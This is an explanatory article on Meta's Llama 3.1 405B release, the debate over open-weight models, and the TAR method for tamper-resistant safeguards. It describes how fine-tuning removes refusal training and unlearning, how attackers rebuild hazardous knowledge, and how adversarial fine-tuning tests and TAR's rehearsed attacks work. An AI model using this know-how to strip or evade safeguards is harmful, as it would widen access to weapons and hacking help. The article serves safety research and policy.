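# Llama 3.1 405B and tamper-resistant safeguards: the open-weight debate of summer 2024

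## Llama 3.1 405B and the safeguards it was released with

Llama 3.1 405B is a large language model that Meta released on 23 July 2024. Anyone could download it, run it on their own computers and alter it. People who work on AI safety were divided over the freedom to alter it, because Meta had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy could retrain it to stop refusing. Nine days after the release, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) proposed a training method called TAR, meant to make safeguards survive such retraining. Much of the argument that summer was about whether any safeguard could survive retraining, and what companies should publish if none did.

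The 405B was the largest of three models, alongside versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Meta published each size as both a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to answer questions, hold a conversation and decline some requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that Meta trained the 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) using 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, almost fifty times the computation used for the largest Llama 2.

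In *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), Meta called the 405B "the first frontier-level open source AI model", and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the open-source policy in an open letter the same day. "Open-weight" is more exact, since Meta released the trained model but not its training data. In *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), the Center for AI Policy pointed out that Meta described the data only as coming from "a variety of data sources", which is far too little detail for anyone to rebuild the model.

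The "frontier-level" claim was closer to the truth. By Meta's own figures, the 405B scored 88.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, against 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 88.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 51.1%, behind GPT-4o's 53.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 59.4%. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, accepted that it belonged in the "GPT-4+ class". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gathered users' reactions and placed it lower. He considered it a solid model that "you can call frontier if you squint", but behind both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in practice.

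The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its *Llama 3.1-405B* page gives the model 128 points, level with OpenAI's model of May 2024 and two below Anthropic's of June. That made it second of the 67 models Epoch tracked at the time. It has since dropped to a tie for 169th of 248, and the leader now has 173 points. So in July 2024 Meta was giving away a model close to the best available, which is why the quality of its safeguards mattered to people who had been unconcerned about earlier releases.

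### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what text it produces. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights after each error. The model learns grammar this way, along with a good deal of chemistry, virology and network security, because the text includes those subjects.

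Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a much smaller dataset, adjusting its weights for a narrower purpose. Meta used it to turn base models into assistants, and a hospital might use it to teach a model the style of clinical notes. It costs a tiny fraction as much as pretraining, and for many developers it is the whole appeal of an open-weight model.

The safeguards Meta trained into Llama 3.1 came from refusal training, which is fine-tuning for safety. Meta's team trained the model on hostile prompts paired with suitable refusals. They added "borderline" prompts, which look dangerous but have a harmless answer, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. The team then tracked how often the model broke a safety policy against how often it refused an innocent question. Refusal training does not remove the model's hazardous knowledge. Unlearning, a more ambitious kind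 of training, is meant to delete that knowledge or at least make it unusable.

Meta also supplied two optional safeguards that developers could run alongside the model. Llama Guard 3, a smaller model, checks the main model's inputs and outputs and flags content in categories such as weapons or child exploitation. It cut policy violations by 65% on average across Meta's benchmarks and by 86% in English, though false refusals in English roughly doubled. The second tool, Prompt Guard, screens for inputs designed to trick the model.

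### Why safeguards come off an open model

When a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers and sells access through an API (an interface for sending requests over the internet), every request passes through its machines. The company can therefore filter requests, ban accounts, or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. A company cannot recall a model in this way once people have downloaded its weights.

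Filters are the easiest safeguard to remove, because Llama Guard is a separate program that users can choose not to run. Companies selling products built on Llama have good reason to keep it on, so it is useful to people who would have behaved well anyway.

Refusal training is inside the weights and takes slightly more effort to undo. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared models from the Llama 3 family, ranging from 1 billion parameters to the 405B, with versions whose safeguards they had removed. They measured knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the 405B, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of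 dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with as many as 95%.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two figures, accuracy and compliance, to estimate how much dangerous help a model would give. The product stays low at nearly every model size with safeguards on, but rises with size when they are off, because larger models know more. They call the difference the safety gap. It is a rough measure, since the knowledge questions are harmless and a model may do worse on truly dangerous ones, but it bears directly on Meta's largest model, because an attacker gains more by removing the refusals of a more capable model.

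Meta published the 405B's base model alongside the safer version. The base model never had refusal training, so there are no refusals to remove. It is awkward to use because it continues text instead of answering questions, but developers routinely fine-tune base models into assistants, and they can leave out refusal training when they do.

Researchers already knew by July 2024 that fine-tuning could remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a co-author of the TAR paper, explained in a talk on *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that Llama 2's safeguards resisted hostile prompts well but could be removed with a couple of steps of fine-tuning. According to the paper's abstract, earlier researchers had also undone unlearning with very little training. The Center for AI Policy put the cost of removing Llama 2's safeguards at $200. When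 Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, outside developers produced versions without the restrictions within days, as Will Knight reported in *A New Trick Could Block the Misuse of Open Source AI* (2024), an article for WIRED.

Ordinary safeguards have not improved much either. In May 2026 the Financial Times described removing the protections from Meta's later Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes and counted thousands of altered models in circulation (republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). Google called the problem "a known technical challenge facing all open models", and Meta declined to comment. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the evidence, rates the available protections for open-weight models as "immature".

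### Meta's tests before release

If the safeguards will fail, the case for releasing a model has to depend on what the model can do without them. Meta tested for this, or at least something close to it, in two studies of uplift, meaning the extra help a person gets from the model beyond what a web search provides.

The cybersecurity study, described more fully in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), had 62 volunteers, all Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half, the novices, had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each spent an hour trying to break into a practice system with only the internet to help, then an hour on a different target of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405B. With the model's help, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically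 significant, and no novice finished every phase of either challenge.

This is weaker evidence than "no significant uplift" suggests. The volunteers' results varied so widely that the study could have detected only a large effect, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone also worked without the model first, so practice from the first hour may have inflated the model's apparent benefit in the second. Some volunteers were short of time in the second hour, which would have had the opposite effect. Novices showed a 22% gain, which might be noise or a real effect.

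The chemical and biological study was more careful. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, covering every stage from obtaining the agent to delivering it. The teams had either no formal scientific training or a moderate amount. Control teams used only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 models with web search, code execution and a library of several hundred relevant scientific papers. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans for accuracy, detail, ability to avoid detection and chance of success, using a structured procedure to reconcile their judgments.

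The teams with Llama did not do significantly better than those without it. This was true for each model, the 70B and the 405B, and for both chemical and biological scenarios. Meta concluded that the release carried a low risk of increasing the danger from such weapons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions a preliminary study to check that the sample was large enough, but gives neither the number of participants nor the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the test might have missed.

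### Testing the model an attacker would have

Mowshowitz objected that Meta had not said its testers were given a model without safeguards. Attackers will have such a model, so he argued that a test of uplift counts only if the testers have one too. Otherwise, very little can be learned from the results. Ideally, testers should also be free to fine-tune the model and build tools around it, because its release will permanently allow the public to do both. He did not think the 405B was dangerous, but he worried that these tests would not have detected the danger if there had been any.

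The Center for AI Policy independently reached the same view on 26 July. It said Meta had run "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system", and it saw no evidence of any test of whether the model would help with biological weapons once its guardrails were removed.

Meta's record is a little better than its critics acknowledged. In a separate phishing test, the model tried to persuade simulated victims to compromise their security. Wan and colleagues used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3, without the safety tuning, so that refusals would not hide the model's ability. The chemical and biological teams had a good set of tools, which meets part of Mowshowitz's demand. But Meta did not state which version participants used in either uplift study, and its case on weapons and hacking relied on those two studies. This omission is harder to excuse because the phishing test shows that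 people at Meta understood the problem.

A year later OpenAI took the objection as its starting point. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025, it tried to build the most dangerous version that a well-funded attacker could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) say that earlier safety evaluations of open models, citing the Llama 3 paper, had "one key flaw": they examined only the released version. The attacker they imagined could not build such a model from scratch, but had expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The team removed the model's refusals and then, separately, trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

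Testing only the released version of a model can miss dangers that appear once the model is altered. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the human expert baseline.

The results across all the tests were milder. The altered model improved substantially in biology but stayed below o3, OpenAI's closed model of the time, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. It also still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Extra training in hacking had almost no effect. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available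 in open models, and this contributed to the decision to release it.

OpenAI acknowledges that this comparison has a weakness, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release appearing responsible. Its study also scored an unrestrained model only on benchmarks and did not observe novices trying to use it. Meta did test people, but the model they used may have been refusing their requests. A study of people using an unrestrained model would answer Mowshowitz more fully than either.

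Few developers have gone even as far as OpenAI. Dombrowski and colleagues looked through the public documents of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek in 2025 and found no indication that any of them had evaluated a model after removing its safeguards. They add that Meta does not report the methods or results of its weapons evaluations. That is too harsh on Llama 3.1, for which Meta described the method at some length but withheld the numbers. Little had changed by 2026, when Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating such tests as "a necessary step for open-weight release".

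## Arguments for and against releasing the weights

Meta's tests covered one model, but the letter Zuckerberg published with it, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", also defended releasing later models. He argued that open models would be safer and more widely useful than closed ones, and he expected governments to come to agree. Mowshowitz replied that week that he could accept the release of this model, but he rejected nearly every reason Zuckerberg gave for it. He feared that the same policy would one day lead Meta to release a dangerous model that it could not withdraw.

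### Zuckerberg's case

Part of the case for release was commercial. A company that builds its products on a closed model depends on the model's owner, and Zuckerberg had experienced that kind of dependence during years of building apps under Apple's rules. He wanted Llama to become the AI equivalent of Linux, the free operating system that much of the technology industry runs on. Prices partly supported his argument. Any firm could host the 405B, so hosts competed, and some charged about $3 per million tokens for both input and output, while OpenAI charged $5 for input and $15 for output with GPT-4o. Other hosts, however, charged as much as $35 for output.

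Zuckerberg's safety argument treated accidents and deliberate misuse separately. He argued that accidents should be rarer with open models because outsiders can inspect them and find faults. He expected large institutions to counter misuse by individuals or small groups by running the same models with far more computing power, roughly as Meta polices its own social networks. Hostile states have computing power too, but Zuckerberg thought China would steal closed models anyway, so keeping models closed would mostly deny them to allies, universities and small firms.

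He also argued that open models would stop a few companies from holding all the power. Some free-software developers found this odd coming from Meta. *Zuckerberg* (2024), on the free-software news site LWN, called the claim that Llama is open source "debatable at best", and readers pointed out that Llama's licence restricts competitors and that few organisations could train such a model. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future made a similar complaint in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). He agreed that open-source AI was important, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's version. The complaint is fair, though Meta gave up the power to withdraw the model.

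### Mowshowitz's objection to the pledge

Mowshowitz expected the direct effects of the 405B to be positive. He foresaw some spam and phishing, for which cheaper models would do nearly as well, and he had "zero problem" with the release of the 70B. But he was dismayed that Zuckerberg seemed to be promising to keep releasing models however capable they became, unless somebody prevented it. If Zuckerberg had accepted some limit, even one well beyond the 405B, Mowshowitz would have called the whole thing good on balance.

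Neither of them predicted a disaster from this model, so the lack of one is little evidence of who was right. Some supporters of open weights still treated the uneventful days after the release as proof that the worriers had been wrong. Mowshowitz found little new in the debate and told readers they could skip the letter and his answer to it. When he asked on Twitter for arguments he had missed, he got a few interesting replies.

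### Wide access and defence

The comparison with Linux depends on people wanting their own systems to be safe. Someone who runs an insecure copy of Linux mostly harms themselves, so they have good reason to fix it, and they can usually try again after a failure. A dangerous AI model may harm people other than the person running it, and that person may intend the harm. Mowshowitz agreed that openness to inspection is an advantage, but he thought Zuckerberg had treated it as the only consideration.

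On computing power, he argued that Meta keeps spammers in check because its tools are better than theirs, and that giving both sides the same model removes that advantage. He added that many attacks have no obvious defender. A social network can filter out fake accounts, but nobody runs an equivalent filter against a new pathogen. And if competition pushes companies to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, open models leave no way to restrain them short of monitoring every computer.

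One LWN reader also argued that sufficiently powerful AI should stay closed, because attack is easier than defence. Another replied that the science behind nuclear and biological weapons is already widely known, and that production is the hard part. Meta's uplift studies were too small, or reported in too little detail, to settle whether that is true.

The evidence about hacking is now better. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A week later the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued guidance on the same kind of attack. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding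 up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) noted similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany.

Mowshowitz's side would have expected this, with two large qualifications. Resellers supply access to models through an API, so attackers could still have used AI if nobody had published any weights. The NCSC also said that the attacks targeted no new weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no new capability. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and they mainly caught organisations that had neglected basic precautions.

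Zuckerberg assumed that defenders with equal access to AI would make equal use of it. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, doubts this. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his warning that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. At the time of the warning, in September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months. Attacks had not risen to match, which gave Zuckerberg's side some support, but they did rise later.

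Openness to inspection can help people repair software, but published fixes can also help attackers until users receive them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes had reached users.

Some attackers may not need to remove a model's safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the same series, a set of tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused none of them. Making refusals harder to remove would not help with a model that rarely refuses.

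### Keeping weights secret

Zuckerberg's claim about theft persuaded fewer people than any of his others. Mowshowitz granted that security at the leading laboratories was "woefully inadequate", but concluded that they should improve it. He noted that Meta guards many of its own technical secrets, which would be pointless if secrets could never be kept. And if every model would end up in hostile hands, the time to stop a dangerous one would be before anybody built it. Several strong advocates of open weights also disagreed with Zuckerberg about theft.

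If companies can keep their weights private, they gain time before open models catch up, and several groups have tried to measure how much. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score to the release of the open model. By this measure the 405B was 71 days behind at release. The best open model of December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

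These figures may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are not publicly available. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate deserves at least as much weight.

In hacking, where a delay has obvious value, estimates of how far open models trail closed ones are fairly close. Barry's October 2026 study for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested slightly older open models and reported a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Half a year is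 long enough to find and patch a lot of software, but much too short for anyone planning to keep a capability out of circulation for good.

The lag is only weak evidence against Zuckerberg's prediction of theft, since a government that stole a model would be unlikely to publish it. But rivals can also learn from a closed model without access to its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Zuckerberg defends the practice on the grounds that "you can learn from anything you can observe". If he is right about how well it works, keeping the weights private protects less than Mowshowitz hoped, because the company still has to sell access to the outputs that rivals can train on.

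### The United States and China

Zuckerberg argued that America's strength is decentralised, open innovation, and that closing American models would put the country's lead at risk. Mowshowitz called this "Obvious Nonsense". He wrote that Linux is good, but that nobody maintains it to keep America ahead in operating systems. He expected developers to use the 405B mainly to build other models, and thought its largest effect might be to help America's rivals catch up.

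A commenter replied that Zuckerberg's position was at least coherent, because America can gain an advantage from an open system that helps both countries if American developers benefit more than Chinese developers do. The same commenter suspected that Zuckerberg's real worry was that OpenAI and other competitors would lobby for safety rules that shut Meta out. Another pointed out that, as far as they knew, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not lobbying for California's AI safety bill, the obvious way to get such rules.

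Chinese companies have since taken Meta's place as the leaders in open-weight models. Lambert's (2026) timeline of important open-weight releases in *Open Language Models* lists eleven between Llama 3.1 and August 2026, ten from Chinese companies and one, gpt-oss, from OpenAI. Raschka estimates that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models in December 2026, about three months further behind than the Chinese model Kimi.

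That counts against the idea that openness would keep America in front, at least among open models, although the best closed models are still American. It does not prove Mowshowitz right either, because the timeline cannot show how much Llama helped the Chinese companies. It weakens the case for an American limit on releases, since Kimi and GLM would still be free to download. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) records that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

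### Renting a model or owning one

One commenter on Mowshowitz's reply suggested that Meta could provide most of the benefits without releasing the weights. It could sell cheap access through an API that allowed fine-tuning, form partnerships with the few research groups able to study such a large model, and promise not to delete customers' data or fine-tuned models. The idea was realistic, since that same week OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune its small GPT-4o mini model through its API, with a free daily allowance until late September.

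The reply was that no such promise would be credible. Meta might lose interest, change its chief executive or go bankrupt, and even a company that meant to keep its word could receive a legal order to take something down. The commenter who had proposed the API conceded that the argument was stronger than it had first seemed. The 405B is too large for ordinary computers, so most people would run it on rented machines anyway, but anyone with a backup could move to another host.

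Events have made the worry look less theoretical. In June 2026 the White House in effect barred Anthropic from offering its Claude Fable 5 model to users outside the United States, and Anthropic withdrew it altogether, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. Anthropic was offering a newer version to the public by September, but a business that relied on the old one would have had to do without it until then. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says open weights are the only way an AI can truly be its user's property.

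An argument on each side rests on the fact that nobody can switch off a downloaded model. A hospital can therefore rely on its copy, but a criminal can also keep using one. Meta's licence forbids many harmful uses, but Mowshowitz saw no reason to think it would stop people, especially abroad. Safeguards that survived fine-tuning would ease this conflict by making the model less useful to criminals while letting hospitals keep their copies.

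### Where to draw a limit

Mowshowitz complained that Zuckerberg was arguing against a world with no open models, which hardly anyone wanted. He thought the dispute was over whether to limit what open models can do at a given time, and whether they should have to meet ordinary safety rules. He welcomed an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which found growing agreement that some future models might need a restricted release while others could safely be open.

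American officials took a similar position. On 30 July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor risks without restricting any currently available weights. NTIA (2024), which studied models with both civilian and dangerous uses, found too little evidence to say that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It wanted the government to collect more evidence and keep the option of restricting certain classes of weights later. These recommendations gave Zuckerberg the outcome he wanted for the 405B while accepting the principle Mowshowitz wanted for its successors, but they did not specify a level of danger at which the policy should change.

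California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Meta had used less than half that many for the 405B, and Mowshowitz saw no sign that Meta had limited training to stay under the threshold. He expected the largest model of the next generation to exceed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

A threshold based on training is particularly weak for open models, because people can keep improving the models after release. By February 2025, researchers had published a set of about a thousand worked examples that could cheaply teach a model like the 405B to reason at length before answering. Nobody could have tested for that in July 2024. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights therefore has to leave some margin for techniques that do not exist yet, and no one has a good way to estimate how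 much.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose tying the conditions of release to a model's tested capabilities. More advanced systems would face stricter requirements, and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. They want common standards because each developer currently decides alone.

Meta has also moved towards limiting what it releases. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) read this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. In August 2026 Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favour of broadly distributed AI, again warning against concentrating control of advanced AI in a few hands. On the same day Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough for a personal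 computer. It also said it would give developers a way to access Muse Spark 1.2, a more powerful model that it did not release openly that day.

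## TAR and the case that safeguards can survive fine-tuning

People who propose limiting open releases usually assume that anyone can strip a model's safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build safeguards that are hard to remove. They wrote that people had considered tamper resistance very challenging, and some had thought it intractable, because no method had yet done much to protect a language model against changes to its weights.

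"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" predicted that progress would ease the conflict between openness and safety and also help developers legally. Tort law, which covers civil claims for harm, requires a developer to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. By 2024 anyone could foresee that people would fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight model, so a company might breach this duty without meaning to. A developer could cite tamper-resistant training in court as a precaution. If the training worked well, though, courts might come to expect it, and a developer who left it out would be in a worse position than before.

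### The attacker TAR is meant to stop

The attacker in TAR's threat model has all the weights and can change any of them, but has far less computing power than pretraining needs. Tamirisa and colleagues considered attacks of roughly 1,000 to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. They excluded attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the pretraining budget, since they could train an unrestricted model from scratch.

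By a rough calculation, the longest attacks in the paper processed about 80 million tokens, against about 15 trillion in pretraining. An attacker who used 1% of the pretraining computation could fine-tune on nearly two thousand times as many tokens as those attacks did. A LessWrong commenter had a similar worry about RepNoise, an earlier defence. They suggested that hobbyists unlocking a chatbot might raise a million dollars or more between them, and that a state or a large terrorist group might spend 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model. The commenter saw no promising way to stop attackers with that much money.

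RepNoise, from earlier in 2024, trains a model so that harmful text produces something like random noise in its internal activity. TAR draws more on the "self-destructing models" of Henderson and colleagues (2023), who simulated an attacker's fine-tuning during training and taught the model to respond badly to it. They worked with BERT-style models, an older kind that doesn't write text as a chatbot does.

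*Immunization against harmful fine tuning attacks*, by the RepNoise team, sets out what a successful defence would need. The model has to resist harmful fine-tuning, either permanently or for some minimum number of steps, and still do well on harmless tasks. Its resistance should extend to harmful data that the defender never saw. Ideally, people could still fine-tune it for harmless purposes. TAR is designed for the weaker kind of resistance, in which an attack takes more fine-tuning but remains possible.

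### Rehearsing the attack

TAR begins with a safeguard that need not be tamper-resistant. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used an unlearning method they call Random Mapping, which trains the model to produce random patterns of internal activity when it reads hazardous text, while still predicting ordinary text sensibly. With Random Mapping alone, the model's accuracy on the biosecurity part of WMDP starts at 27.3%, close to guessing, but averages 59.4% after fine-tuning attacks.

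The second stage rehearses those attacks. The training program repeats a cycle, or "outer step", 750 times:

1. It copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. It runs the attacked copy on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not use, and calculates a tamper-resistance loss, which is high if the attack is succeeding.
3. It runs the original model on harmless text and calculates a retain loss, which is high if the model is getting worse at ordinary work.
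4. It adjusts the original weights to reduce both losses, then discards the attacked copy.

A full run therefore contains about 48,000 steps of simulated attack. The program also measures the tamper-resistance loss at intermediate steps, for example every fourth step, so that one run represents attacks of many lengths.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{TR}})\big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}})$$

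Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathrm{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after an attack. $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over attacks drawn from it. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss on the hazardous text $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{TR}}$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is the retain loss on the harmless text $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}}$. The two $\lambda$s control how much each loss counts. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 for $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ and 1 for $\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}$.

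The retain loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta,x)+\lVert h_{\theta}(x)-h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token in a harmless passage $x$. The second part penalises drift, measured as the squared distance between the model's internal activity on that passage, $h_{\theta}(x)$, and the activity of the model as it stood after the initial safeguard, whose weights are $\theta_{G_0}$. Removing this part lowers accuracy from 54.9% to 49.6% on the MMLU subjects that the model is supposed to retain.

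The difficulty is in working out how to adjust $\theta$. The tamper-resistance loss belongs to the attacked weights, which depend on the original ones through as many as 64 steps of training. Differentiating through all of those steps is impractical for a model with 8 billion weights. If $\delta(\theta)$ is the change that the attacker makes, the attacked weights are $\theta'=\theta+\delta(\theta)$, and the chain rule gives

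$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\theta')=\Big(I+\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta'}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\theta')$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), $I$ is the identity matrix and $\top$ marks a transpose. TAR's first-order shortcut treats $\delta$ as a constant. The expensive term $\partial\delta/\partial\theta$ then disappears, leaving only the gradient at the attacked weights. So the program works out which adjustment would make the attacked copy safer and applies it to the original. It ignores the fact that a different starting point would have sent the attack down a different path. The shortcut comes from meta-learning, where researchers use it to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. TAR looks for starting weights from which the model learns one subject badly.

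### Why entropy worked

An attacker fine-tunes a model by lowering its cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives little probability to the token that comes next. The obvious defence is to train for a high cross-entropy loss after the attack, as earlier work on self-destructing models did. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps but was low again at later ones, so a real attacker would only have had to keep training. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, and training to maximise it can become unstable.

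They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens, regardless of which one is correct. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is ln(128,256), or about 11.76. At that maximum, the attacker's cross-entropy loss is also about 11.76, whichever token is correct. By the end of training with the entropy loss, the simulated attacker was making little progress at any of its 64 steps.

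Tamirisa and colleagues have an intuition for why this works, but no proof. They wanted to keep the attacker's loss high throughout fine-tuning, whereas the older approach had mostly raised it at the start. The loss stayed high for much longer than the rehearsed attacks lasted. In one 1,000-step attack on the biosecurity model, it stopped falling after about 200 steps and never dropped below 7. Against LLMU, an existing unlearning method, the same attack took fewer than 20 steps to reach the range in which knowledge usually comes back. The plateau ended sooner when the rehearsed attacks were shorter, so a long enough attack might also get past the version trained with 64-step rehearsals.

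### Results on an 8-billion-parameter model

Tamirisa and colleagues ran their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the smaller of the two sizes Meta released in April 2024. They trained a separate model for each hazardous subject, then ran 28 fine-tuning attacks against the biosecurity model and 24 against each of the others. The table gives percentages from the September 2024 version of their paper. It includes RMU, an unlearning method that several of the same researchers had helped develop earlier that year.

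| WMDP subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | MMLU, no defence | MMLU with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 57.7 | 31.3 | 67.3 | 54.9 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.6 | 27.6 | 68.2 | 57.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 39.9 | 29.5 | 68.2 | 55.8 |

Guessing would score 25%, so the undefended model's 70.5% in biosecurity represents 45.5 points of knowledge. After the attacks, the TAR model scored 6.3 points above guessing and the RMU model 32.7. By that measure, attackers regained about 14% of the lost knowledge against TAR and 72% against RMU. This slightly overstates the recovery against RMU, which had left 6.2 points in place before the attacks. Measured from each model's own score before the attacks, the shares are 16% and 67%. TAR is a large improvement over RMU by either measure, and the TAR model was about as safe after the attacks as the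 RMU model was before them.

TAR's tamper resistance came with a loss of general ability. The biosecurity model lost 12.4 points on the retained MMLU subjects, while RMU lost 1.5. Tamirisa and colleagues call the trade-off "modest", which seems generous for a model that a company would release in competition with others. A developer can recover some of the ability by lowering $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ from 4 to 1, which keeps MMLU at 62.5% but lets attackers raise biosecurity accuracy to 40.8%. A real release would presumably also need protection in all three subjects at once, which could reduce general ability further.

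The results on harmless fine-tuning were more encouraging. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its WMDP score stayed at 24.0%. Part of the gain may be ability that TAR had removed, but the model could still be fine-tuned for harmless purposes.

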